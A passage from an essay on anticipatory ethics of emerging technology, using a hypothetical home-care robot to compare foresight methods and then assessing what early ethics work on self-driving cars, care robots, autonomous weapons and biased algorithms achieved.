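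*Anticipating Ethical Issues in Emerging IT* (Brey, 2012) gives an example of analysis at this level, about "ambient intelligence" (rooms whose built-in electronics respond to the people in them). Marc Langheinrich had identified four core features of this technology that affect privacy: it is everywhere, it goes unnoticed, it senses what people do, and it extends memory. The home robot also senses what people do, and would extend memory if it stored its recordings.

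The conclusions about cameras and force hold whether capable home robots arrive in three years or in thirty. But they depend on the choice of technique, since a sensor that measured only distances would reveal much less about visitors than a camera.

The artifact level concerns what a type of product does in most of its uses, and the remote operator matters most at this level. Brey gives the example of smartphones, whose design creates a risk that phone companies or others will track their owners. The home robot's design similarly lets an operator see into the house. The people in the house can see the robot but not its operator, so they may not know when somebody is watching.

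Estimates of how much operators will see inside homes depend on forecasts of how quickly robots improve and how many are sold. If a household robot works three hours a day and an operator controls it for 20% of that time, the operator sees into the house for about 219 hours a year. Better software that cut the share to 1% would reduce this to 11 hours, but better robots would also sell in larger numbers. Operators would see into homes for a total of 219,000 hours a year through a thousand early robots, and about 1.1 million hours through 100,000 improved ones. Faster progress could therefore give each household more privacy while exposing many more households. Rules about who may watch would be useful whether progress is fast or slow.

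The application level concerns particular users, purposes and settings. Brey considers the purpose itself, side effects on users and effects on other people. The daughter may ask whether a machine should care for her father at all, whether it will frighten him, and whether his visiting nurse objects to appearing on camera. Her father's dementia also makes the remote operator a harder problem. Most buyers can read the company's terms and accept or refuse them, but Brey points out that some users, such as young children and mentally incompetent adults, cannot give informed consent. The father might agree to an operator in the morning and forget by the afternoon that there is one.

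| Level | Holds at any pace of progress | Depends on a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Cameras take in visitors as well as residents, and arms that lift useful loads can hurt people | When robots will reliably notice a person in the way |
| Artifact | Remote operators can see into the home | How long robots will need operators, and for how much of the day |
| Application | Some people with dementia cannot give informed consent to an operator | How many of them will live with a robot, and for how many hours without human company |

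The conclusions in the middle column are enough to justify some design rules, such as requiring a light that shows when an operator is connected. A government deciding how many inspectors to hire, or whether it can train fewer care workers, also needs the forecasts.

### Forecasting, identifying and evaluating

Brey tells ethicists studying artifacts and applications to begin with existing forecasts and then consult engineers, forecasters, historians, sociologists and marketing experts. They may even take ideas from science fiction if they check whether they are feasible.

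Brey's 2017 survey describes several techniques, including the Delphi method, which he calls a way to get better judgements from a structured group. A facilitator might ask twenty experts to estimate anonymously what share of a home robot's work will need an operator in 2031. The experts then see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons and can revise their own. After a few rounds, the facilitator takes the median. Anonymity keeps a famous or forceful expert from dominating the group, but it can't correct a mistake that all the experts share.

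A thorough forecast would cover every combination of user, setting and task. Even six kinds of user, five settings and ten tasks would give a home robot 300 applications. Brey concedes that limited time and money will rule out such a forecast, and he wants ethicists to concentrate on uses that could harm people, violate their rights or distribute benefits unjustly.

To identify issues, ethicists turn each value on a list into conditions they can check, then compare the forecast with those conditions. Brey describes information privacy as the right to control access to information about oneself. For the home robot, this could mean that residents can tell when an operator is connected and can refuse the connection. A light and a button would meet these conditions for many residents, but not for one who no longer remembers what the light means.

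Brey's checklist has dozens of entries under harms, rights, justice and well-being. He accepts that every checklist is incomplete. Most would omit, for example, the proposal that advanced robots should have rights. He therefore also recommends searching the literature and drawing on the moral views of the people affected.

Ethicists then evaluate how serious each issue is, how likely it is to become significant, and how it conflicts with others. An operator who looks in regularly might notice that the father has fallen, so protecting his privacy could delay help. The ethicists might propose rules for the whole industry, decide who is responsible for an operator's misconduct, or advise the company to blur the picture until the robot detects an emergency. But Brey gives no procedure for weighing delayed help against a loss of privacy, so two ethicists could follow all his steps and give the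 company opposite advice.

### The approaches Brey wanted to improve

The philosophers Elin Palm and Sven Ove Hansson proposed ethical technology assessment in 2006. It deals with uncertainty by keeping forecasts short-term. Ethicists stay in close contact with developers and repeatedly check the developers' plans against nine issues, including privacy, sustainability, and control and power. An ethicist who visited the robot company every few months would soon learn about the operators.

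Brey considered this approach workable but vague, because Palm and Hansson did not specify what ethicists should find out from developers or how to analyse it. He also found the list too short. It leaves out informed consent, so an ethicist who relied on it could miss the father's problem. In his companion paper, Brey added that the approach covers only the near future. This is a weakness when preparing legislation but matters less when improving a robot that goes on sale next year.

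Marianne Boenink, Tsjalling Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding (2010) designed techno-ethical scenarios to allow for changes in moral views. The writer of a scenario first describes current beliefs, practices and rules, then uses arguments from past disputes about technology to work out how moral debate might develop, and finally imagines its most plausible ending. Their own scenario concerned medical experiments on people in the Netherlands between 2010 and 2030.

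A scenario for home robots might begin with today's expectation that nobody watches people at home without their permission. Companies would promise safety, and critics would object to surveillance. By 2040, most families might think of a robot's operator much as they now think of a cleaner who has a key. This partly answers Nordmann's objection that people today can't know the values of a changed world, because the change in values is part of the scenario.

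Brey's main criticism is that such scenarios predict how people will settle a controversy, not how they should. Public debate can overlook important issues. People with dementia, for example, seldom take part in it, so a plausible scenario might end with a settlement that ignores them. A scenario might also include a controversy that rests on a misunderstanding of the robot. This is a good reason not to use scenarios as a complete ethical method. But Boenink and her colleagues meant them to help policymakers anticipate controversies, and policymakers need to know about misguided ones too.

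The EU's ETICA project studied emerging information technologies by combining many sources about the future, in the hope that their separate biases would matter less. Its researchers took ethical issues from government documents, academic papers and companies' published visions, and searched the literature for correlations between technologies and moral concepts. They then arranged the issues in a matrix, ranked them and made recommendations to policymakers. For robots, such a matrix can include issues specific to household helpers, companions or soldiers, as well as general ones such as privacy and responsibility.

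Brey called ETICA possibly the most elaborate approach so far, and he shares its division between identifying and evaluating issues. But he noted that many of its sources did not use the methods of futures research, and he wanted independent checks on their predictions. Combining sources does not help if they all repeat the same error, and several early writers on robots took their sales figures from one trade body. Brey also found that the project's analysis of robotics dealt mostly with generic issues and examined only a few types of robot in detail. A reader seeking guidance on the home robot might learn that cameras threaten privacy but nothing about operators.

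Brey made these criticisms to motivate his own method, and he admits in his later survey that his preference for it is subjective. His method is more detailed than the others about what to examine, but it depends just as much on good forecasts. In a footnote to the survey, he also cites Federica Lucivero's warning that scientists and engineers tend to promote hopeful visions that help them sell their ideas. This warning applies to the engineers he would consult at the technology level.

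### Plausible futures instead of likely ones

Umbrello, Bernstein and colleagues (2023), in *From speculation to reality*, reported on using Brey's method in TechEthos, an EU-funded project on climate engineering, extended reality and neurotechnologies. They found four gaps. The method did not make enough use of foresight, consulted mainly experts, did not explain how the choice of time horizon affects the results, and looked for harms more than benefits. Their revised method has six steps, which for the home robot might be as follows:

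1. Describe the robot and its uses in detail, including the remote operator.
2. Examine the underlying philosophical questions, such as whether good care requires a human carer.
3. Identify the values involved, such as privacy, dignity and safety.
4. Study the stories people tell about such machines, such as "be careful what you wish for".
5. Talk to the people involved, including operators, family carers and people with early dementia.
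6. Write questions for the designers, such as whether a resident can tell that an operator is watching.

Looking for benefits makes the ethical analysis more realistic. The robot might let the father stay in his own home longer and let his daughter sleep at night. Looking for benefits also raises a question of fairness, because the daughter might get much of the benefit while most of the lost privacy is her father's.

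Talking to more people takes time and money. *Crowdsourcing Impacts* (2022) examined online crowds as a cheaper way to involve the public in foresight. A crowd could quickly suggest problems that the company's engineers had missed. But it would probably include few people with dementia, so someone would still have to consult people with dementia in person.

The most debatable change Umbrello and colleagues made was to replace likely futures with plausible ones, meaning futures whose social, technical and economic details fit together. They wanted to ask who considers a future likely, on what evidence and with what motives. These are good questions about humanoids, since some of the best-known forecasts come from people with money at stake. But a future with a 2% chance and one with a 40% chance can both be plausible, and an ethicist with time to study only one needs to know the difference.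 Giving a rough range of probabilities, along with who estimated it and why, would address most of the worry about hidden motives and still show which futures are more likely.

### Which uncertainties can people reduce?

Nanayakkara, Diakopoulos and Hullman (2020), in *Anticipatory Ethics and the Role of Uncertainty*, wanted to help computer scientists who had to describe the social effects of their research. They compared writing a scenario to building a statistical model of society. The writer chooses which factors to include, estimates how each behaves, and uses them to generate possible outcomes. Each step has its own kind of uncertainty.

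Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing information that somebody could obtain. The daughter may not know how often operators take control, but the company does. Researchers could also ask home-care nurses how people with dementia react to unfamiliar machines.

Ontological uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the model includes the right factors. A scenario that leaves out visitors can't reveal that the robot films them, however accurate its other estimates are. Nanayakkara and colleagues recommend drawing on other fields to find such omissions. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly argues that ethical foresight must cover the technology, the way people interact with it, and the social practice it enters. For the home robot, that practice includes how many hours of human care the father's local authority will pay for.

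Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance, and research beforehand cannot remove it. A leaked video of a robot dropping an old man might spread around the world and lead to a ban, or hardly anyone might see it. In Farmer and Lafond's hardware forecasts, the random shocks are aleatory, while a misjudged average rate is an epistemic error.

The classification helps people decide how to respond to each uncertainty. More research is a good response to epistemic uncertainty, and a wider range of advisers to ontological uncertainty. If the outcome depends on chance, the company needs a plan for several outcomes. But the classification doesn't measure any of the uncertainties, and the people building a scenario may not recognise that they have left something out. Nanayakkara and colleagues also suspected that researchers tend to expect good consequences from their own work, because they have an incentive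 to produce useful discoveries. They asked whether specialists should anticipate the consequences instead, or help researchers do it.

### Matching the method to the machine's maturity

De Jong argues that the right method depends on how mature the technology is. She pairs Technology Readiness Levels, a nine-point scale that NASA developed to describe a technology's maturity, with a scale of "ethics readiness", the extent to which a technology is ready for detailed ethical scrutiny.

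| Readiness level | State of the technology | Suitable ethical work |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Basic research, up to a proof of concept | Examine the promises people make, who makes them, and the concepts they use |
| 4–6 | Testing and prototypes | Continue that work, and begin to study likely products and their consequences |
| 7–9 | Demonstration in real settings, then sale | Concentrate on specific consequences |

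De Jong calls the early kind of work "meaning-oriented" and the later kind "outcomes-oriented". The early kind is close to what Nordmann recommended, and it needs no forecast because the promises already exist. When De Jong applied the scale to quantum technologies, she found that ethicists were mostly discussing the effects of quantum computers and quantum communication, which were at levels 1 to 3, and relatively neglecting quantum sensors, which were much closer to use.

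She allows an exception for severe dangers, such as the threat quantum computers pose to encryption, which organisations are already preparing for. She thinks such an exception requires realistic, well-supported expectations, and leaves its exact conditions to further research.

The home robot combines technologies at different levels of the scale. Its cameras and remote connection are mature, while its ability to look after a person with dementia unaided might be at level 3. The company can sell it anyway, because human operators make up for what the software can't do. A product can reach level 9 while its most important promised ability is still at the research stage.

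Someone using the scale would have to rate each ability separately, much as de Jong rated each quantum technology. They would study the consequences of remote operation now. For the robot that cares for people by itself, they would first examine the company's promises and what it means by "care". This seems a sensible way to divide the work, and it would keep ethicists from writing detailed rules for a machine that may never work. But the approach has not been tested much, and de Jong's doctoral thesis, *Technological Understanding and Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2026), also concerns quantum technologies.

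### Learning from small trials

When foresight fails, people can still learn by introducing a technology gradually. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel treats a new technology as a social experiment. He asks whether it is acceptable to try it, since nobody may be able to say yet whether it is acceptable in general. Brey reports that van de Poel sets thirteen conditions for a responsible trial, including that organisers inform people properly, contain the hazards as far as they reasonably can, and exclude or protect vulnerable subjects.

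The robot company could begin with a trial in fifty households of healthy adults and record every injury and every visit by an operator. This would reduce uncertainty about accidents much faster than another round of expert forecasts. But if the trial excluded people with dementia for their own protection, the company would learn little about how the robot affects them. It would learn more by including them with a nurse present, but not what happens when they are alone with the robot.

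Brey suggests combining the two approaches, using experiments where good foresight is impossible. Even then, the organisers have to decide beforehand which harms to look for and when to stop.

### Evidence that the methods work

There is very little evidence that any of these methods predicts ethical problems well, or that using one leads to better machines. In 2017 Brey wrote that attempts at prediction had had only limited success and that nobody had yet thoroughly tested current foresight methods. In 2023 Umbrello and colleagues listed testing their revised method empirically as a next step. De Jong cites a 2018 review that found 35 methods for practising ethics in research and innovation, and notes that none has become dominant. Yet according to *From Nano to Quantum* (2025), ethical and social studies of emerging technologies have attracted significant scholarship and funding.

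The lack of testing most weakens conclusions that depend on a forecast. A validated method isn't needed to know, for example, that an operator who uses a robot's cameras can see into the room.

*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) partly tested a list of 14 concerns about the use of personal data by comparing it with the AI Incident Database, which documents failures and misuse of AI systems. Of 36 incidents in education and employment, 35 fitted at least one concern, but the categories included "ethics" and "fairness", which are broad enough to fit many incidents. The incidents had also already happened, so the comparison shows that the list covers known problems, not that anyone could have predicted them.

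A proper test would measure at least the share of problems that ethicists foresaw and the share of their warnings that did not come true. Suppose ethicists list 40 specific problems before a home robot goes on sale. Five years later, records show 25 serious problems, of which 15 were on the list. The ethicists foresaw 60% of the problems, but 25 of their 40 warnings did not come true. Adding more warnings would tend to improve the first figure and worsen the second. Even this test would wrongly count a warning as false if it made the company fix the robot, because the problem would then never appear in the records. Comparing companies that used the method with similar ones that didn't would be more informative, but much harder to arrange.

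Some past exercises are old enough to check against what has happened since. The Dutch scenarios about medical experiments run to 2030, so most of the period they describe is over, and ETICA's work on robots is about fifteen years old. Newer tools also draw on records of actual harm. *RiskLens* (2026) describes BLIP, which collects undesirable consequences of digital technologies from online articles, and Farsight, which shows developers incident reports that resemble the application they are building. These tools are limited to what somebody has recorded. If a robot's operator spies on a man with dementia, the man may be unable to report it, and the incident will not enter any database unless the company logs every connection and lets an outsider inspect the log.

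## What early robot ethics achieved

Ethicists began writing about self-driving cars, care robots and autonomous weapons when these machines were mostly prototypes or plans. All three are now in use, at least on a small scale, so we can test the last part of premise 5, the claim that early work is worth doing, by comparing that work with what happened. People may ignore good advice, and advice they follow may still change nothing if it forbids something nobody was going to do.

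### Self-driving cars and the trolley problem

In September 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, three years after Brin's date. By the spring of 2025 it was providing about 250,000 paid rides a week, but only in a handful of American cities. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride-hailing services by 2021, but it closed its self-driving venture in 2022. In April 2019 Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road by 2020. Tesla began a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

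Ethicists who believed the forecasts had a reason to hurry, and many of them turned to the trolley problem. In this thought experiment, a runaway tram will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Patrick Lin asked which of two motorcyclists a self-driving car should hit if it could not avoid both. The one wearing a helmet is more likely to survive, but a car programmed to hit that rider would punish people for protecting themselves.

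In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked Americans about such cases. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Yet people preferred to ride in cars that would protect them. Bonnefon and colleagues worried that a law requiring self-sacrificing cars might put buyers off and so delay a technology that could save many more lives.

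Some of the same researchers built the Moral Machine, a website that presented visitors with 13 accidents at a time. In each, a self-driving car could stay on course or swerve, and either choice would kill somebody. The accidents differed in nine factors, including the victims' number, age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing the road legally. Awad and colleagues reported in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) that the site had collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one. They also strongly preferred saving people over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries.

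The number of decisions makes chance an unlikely explanation for the main results, but it doesn't make the sample representative. People chose to visit the site, and those who gave their details were mostly young men who had been to college. Even a representative sample would show only what people preferred, not whether a car should act on those preferences.

### Why real crashes are different

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that the trolley problem is a poor model for programming a car. In the trolley problem, one person decides alone, in a moment, and knows exactly who will die, whereas engineers, companies and legislators decide together, long before any crash, and can only estimate the risk of each manoeuvre. The trolley problem also leaves out legal and moral responsibility, which a company that sells cars cannot ignore.

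Johannes Himmelreich added in *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018) that the cases make awkward assumptions about control, since the car can't avoid a crash but can still choose its victim. He wanted ethicists to study ordinary driving, such as how much a car should slow down near a crossing when it can't see the whole pavement. Slowing down protects pedestrians but delays everyone behind. Unlike a human driver, a company makes this choice for a whole fleet. If the fleet passes a million such crossings a day, and the chosen speed carries a one-in-100-million chance of hitting somebody at each one, a car will hit somebody every 100 days on average.

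The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car had already shown how far the Moral Machine's dilemmas, such as whether a car should spare a doctor or a criminal, were from the problems engineers faced. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The employee behind the wheel had been looking at her phone.

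Defenders of trolley cases can reply that the cases are meant to isolate values, as other imaginary machines are, not to describe real crashes. The cases also made the public notice that programmers would be making moral choices. The reply is a good defence of the thought experiment, but a weaker defence of giving it more attention than questions about sensors and safety drivers.

### Germany's commission

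In 2016 Germany's transport ministry appointed a 14-member ethics commission, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, which published 20 rules in June 2017. Under these rules, authorities should license automated vehicles only if the vehicles are expected to do less harm than human drivers. If an accident is unavoidable, the car must put people before animals and property, and must not choose between people by age, sex or physical condition. The commission accepted that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, but said that no standard for genuine dilemmas could be beyond ethical dispute. Other rules covered the shift of responsibility from drivers towards manufacturers and operators, and records showing whether a person or the computer had been driving.

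Several of these ideas became law. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. It also requires cars to store data about their operation, and requires a human supervisor who can approve manoeuvres or switch the car off remotely. Lawmakers therefore used the commission's work four years after its publication and well before driverless taxis were common anywhere.

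It is more doubtful whether the rule about personal characteristics has saved anyone, because no manufacturer is known to have planned a car that would sacrifice the old for the young. The rules on records and responsibility have probably mattered more, because companies had strong commercial reasons to leave both vague.

### What went wrong on the road

The safety record of driverless taxis is encouraging so far. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), Kusano and colleagues studied 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without anyone at the wheel. They estimated that the cars had about 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same places, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. The researchers worked for Waymo, but the study was peer-reviewed. It could not show whether the cars prevent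 deaths, because at the US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, fewer than one death would be expected in 56.7 million miles.

The worst scandal began in San Francisco in October 2023, when a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because officials said the company had not told them about the dragging. Cruise later admitted filing a false report in a federal investigation, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the taxi business.

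Cruise's driverless cars also depended heavily on people. The *New York Times* reported in November 2023 that remote staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Waymo's staff advise its cars instead of steering them, but relying on them can also cause delays. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, so many Waymo cars sent confirmation requests at once that some blocked junctions. Waymo also recalled its software that month because cars had driven past stopped school buses.

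These are much closer to Himmelreich's subject than to the Moral Machine's. Lawmakers have since dealt with some of them. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 makes an authorised company responsible for how a self-driving car behaves, and makes it a crime to withhold certain safety information from regulators. A Californian law that took effect in July 2026 lets the police send a manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks traffic rules.

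Some broader early work did cover these problems. In *Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design*, Dodig-Crnkovic, Holstein and Pelliccione (2021) took a list of requirements they had developed for self-driving cars and adapted it to robots in general. The list included which information to disclose and to whom, access to data after accidents, ways for people to intervene in a major failure, and what to do when a network is unavailable. It applies well to both Cruise's silence and Waymo's stranded cars.

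But the list also included fairness, dignity, sustainability, employment and trust, so almost any problem would have fitted under one of its headings. A company could not have used it to decide which problem to work on first. When the three researchers independently ranked the requirements for different types of robot, they disagreed about which mattered most. A regulator in 2021 could have used the list as a reminder to consider disclosure, but could not have learned from it that disclosure would bring down a company within three years.

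### Care robots that needed care

Dodig-Crnkovic and colleagues found that nearly all their requirements for cars applied to other robots, but they had to add the psychological effects of companion robots, including deception. Ethicists had been warning about these effects for years. Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in 2006 that robots could not give old people real company or concern, and that care homes would probably use them to cut staff. Noel Sharkey raised similar fears about children in 2008. He and Amanda Sharkey later described six concerns about robot care for old people in *Granny and the robots*, including less human contact, loss of privacy, a feeling of being handled like an object, and deception.

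Torras, in *Ethics of Social Robotics*, describes how robots might leave people isolated. A person may find a robot so undemanding that human relationships seem too much trouble, and relatives may visit less because the robot is providing the care. Some old people may also believe that a robot assistant cares about them, even if nobody intends to deceive them. One field study she cites found that people wanted an assistant robot to communicate like a human much more than they wanted it to look or behave like one. A designer who gives people what they want may therefore strengthen the illusion.

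The Japanese government expected care robots to spread quickly. In its 2015 robot strategy, it hoped that by 2020 four in five people receiving care would accept some help from robots. By 2018 it had spent more than $300 million on developing them, according to the anthropologist James Wright. Yet in a 2019 survey of more than 9,000 Japanese care institutions, only about 10% had introduced any care robot. The survey measured adoption rather than willingness to accept robots, so it doesn't directly test the government's target, but it shows that care robots were still uncommon.

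Wright saw why during fieldwork at a care home in Kanagawa prefecture for his book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). The home tried three robots. Staff abandoned Hug, a lifting machine, within days because wheeling it from room to room took too long and few residents found it comfortable. Pepper, a small humanoid, led exercise sessions, but residents joined in only when a care worker stood beside it and copied its movements. The staff liked Paro, a furry robot seal, better, but they had to supervise two of the residents who used it. One kept trying to pull off its fur, and the other became so attached to it that she refused to eat or go to bed without it.

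Residents at this home lost some human contact because the robots worked badly and needed staff time that could otherwise have gone to residents. The ethicists had feared such a loss, but from robots that worked well enough to replace people. The woman who would not eat without Paro is a good example of the emotional dependence they described, although she is only one person.

Larger studies give little sign that robots have replaced staff in care homes. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka used regional differences in subsidies to estimate the effect of robots on Japanese nursing homes. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers on flexible contracts and had less trouble keeping staff. The robots were mostly simple aids such as bed monitors, so the result may not hold for machines that can wash and dress people.

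As for deception, a trial led by Wendy Moyle in 28 Australian care homes compared a working Paro, a Paro with its electronics switched off, and usual care among 415 residents with dementia. Video recordings showed that residents talked to the working robot and looked at it more than they did the inactive one. Residents with the working robot also appeared less agitated in the recordings than those receiving usual care, but the groups did not differ on a standard agitation questionnaire. If a stuffed toy provides much of the benefit, a care home has less reason to accept whatever deception the robot adds. But people have long given dolls to patients with dementia, so the robot's deception may not be new.

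The early warnings had some influence on guidance. In 2010, a group convened by British research councils wrote principles for robotics, including one that designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable people and should make it clear that a robot is a machine. In 2016, the British Standards Institution published a guide to the ethical design of robots that lists deception and addiction among the hazards. Both documents are voluntary, and so few robots are in use that it is hard to find a design they changed.

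Torras thinks that ethics usually lags far behind technology, but that the slow spread of social robots gives people a rare chance to reflect in time. She still calls the reflection urgent. The two claims are compatible if studying how robots affect people takes a long time, but slow adoption by itself weakens the case for haste. Machines that simulate affection did eventually spread quickly, as chatbots on phones. The research on emotional dependence was relevant to them, although much of it was about robots.

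### The campaign against autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the user may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. The definition depends on what the machine does, so a remotely controlled drone doesn't count, and an autonomous weapon doesn't have to use AI.

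Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, it might be impossible to hold anyone fairly responsible. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and said that experts expected them within 20 to 30 years. A coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in April 2013. Campaigners had a precedent for acting before a weapon was in use. In 1995 states had banned blinding laser weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate arms.

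States began discussing autonomous weapons under the same convention in May 2014. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. At the end of 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the latest decisions a missed opportunity. The ICRC (2021) was still confident that states would find a path to binding rules the next year, but they did not.

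In 2023 states asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that the Dutch chair revised a "rolling text" from one session to the next. In September 2025, 42 countries declared the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did.

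The convention's review conference in November 2026 was the natural time to begin negotiations. Seven countries wanted 25 days of talks and a draft treaty in 2027. Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of two years, with a draft by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 states, more than four-fifths of the UN's members, voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution supporting an agreement.

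The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". States instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord over two more years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The experts are to recommend in 2028 whether the accord should be binding. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries backed binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

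People disagreed about how much this achieved. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross again regretted a missed opportunity. It wants states to prohibit weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. The existing laws of war already apply to these weapons, as opponents of a treaty point out, but those laws don't specify how much control a person must keep over an attack.

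The process will have taken about 14 years from the first meeting to the recommendation due in 2028, more than twice as long as the EU needed to propose its Machinery Regulation and bring it fully into effect. Brazil's ambassador told the conference that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Starting early did not help much because a few powerful states could keep prolonging the process.

### What armies are using

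By 2026 both Russia and Ukraine were using drones that could steer themselves to a target. Jamming is a major reason, because a drone with its own guidance can continue after the enemy cuts its radio link. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a small Ukrainian drone, used by dozens of military units, whose onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres.

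*Дрон сам знаходить і знищує ціль*, from the Ukrainian news outlet РБК-Україна, reports that Ukrainian strikes with this kind of guidance rose tenfold during 2026. It also describes Ukraine's first large trial of such systems against moving vehicles. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to the target from more than 500 metres away and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Six of the seven companies passed by hitting the target at least twice in three attempts. This is a lenient test of reliability, since a system that hit only half the time would have an even chance of passing. The trial did not test whether a drone could tell a military vehicle from a civilian one.

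A drone that follows a target picked by a person is not an autonomous weapon by the usual definition. Russia's V2U drone appears to go further. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) reports that Ukrainian analysts found its hardware and software could select and attack targets without an operator. Versions recovered in late 2025 had no equipment for outside communication. In July 2026 another Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. People had chosen the station as the target area, and the software had chosen the exact point to hit.

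That attack shows how hard it would be to enforce a rule about human control. One side could say that people chose the target, and the other that the machine did. The maker of the Ukrainian drone told NPR that similar software can help a drone navigate, choose a target or fly towards one, so inspectors might not be able to tell from the outside which of these a drone does. According to a News article, public information often doesn't establish how far people were involved in a particular attack.

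Such weapons are still a small part of the war. Salon estimates that drones with these functions make up a small percentage of the millions both sides have used, though no reliable count exists. Activists quoted in the Los Angeles Times also say that fully autonomous drones have not been widely deployed. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects drones to need operators for some time, because a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone may drift off course and endanger civilians or its own side.

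Campaigners set out to get rules in place before autonomous weapons were deployed, and in that they have failed, or are about to. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), an Amnesty International official said the weapons were "no longer a hypothetical future threat" and urged states to act before armies came to depend on them. This is the control dilemma again, although ignorance about the weapons' effects was not the main obstacle, since states that understood the objections still refused to be bound.

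The early work still left governments with a draft text and twelve years of argument about what human control means, so they would not have to start from nothing if the opposing states changed their minds. It may also have restrained some armies. Salon reports that armies have generally left the choice of targets to human operators for moral reasons. But commanders who distrust the software would also keep a person in charge, and so far there is no good way to tell the two motives apart.

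### Judging a warning when nothing happens

Care robots have not replaced most human carers, no car is known to be programmed to select whom to hit by age, and fully autonomous weapons remain rare. Ethicists warned about all three. Their warnings may have worked, but these harms might have been largely avoided even without them.

Suppose that before any warning there was a chance p that a harm would occur, and that a warning had a chance q of preventing it. If the harm does not occur, the chance that the warning prevented it is

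pq / (pq + 1 − p)

Suppose there was a 50% chance of harm without early robot ethics (p), and a 40% chance that the work would prevent that harm (q). If no harm occurred, the probability that the work prevented it is 29%. If p is 90% instead, the probability is 78%. The same absence of harm is therefore weak evidence of success in the first case and fairly strong evidence in the second. Someone who always thought the danger exaggerated can reasonably conclude that it was a false alarm, while someone who thought harm almost certain can reasonably conclude that the work prevented it.

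Two other kinds of evidence can also help show that early ethics work had an effect: a law that repeats the words of an ethics report, as in Germany, and documents showing that a company had planned a harmful design and dropped it.

Seth Lazar's example of success comes from software. He says biased machine learning has done less harm than readers of the research might have feared, and he credits researchers who showed early that carelessly built systems would discriminate and proposed fixes. In this example p was clearly high, because companies were already selling biased systems.

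Researchers also compared companies that had received a warning with others that had not. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for identifying a person's sex from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test about a year later for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first test had not included, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. Five companies are a small sample, but the first test probably contributed to the improvement.

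This supports only part of Lazar's claim. The programs were already on the market, so the researchers were reacting quickly rather than anticipating future products. Lazar acknowledges that some of the work was early rather than in advance. Serious harm also occurred before anyone measured it. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that American hospitals were already using to choose patients for extra care. It predicted patients' costs instead of how ill they were, and less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

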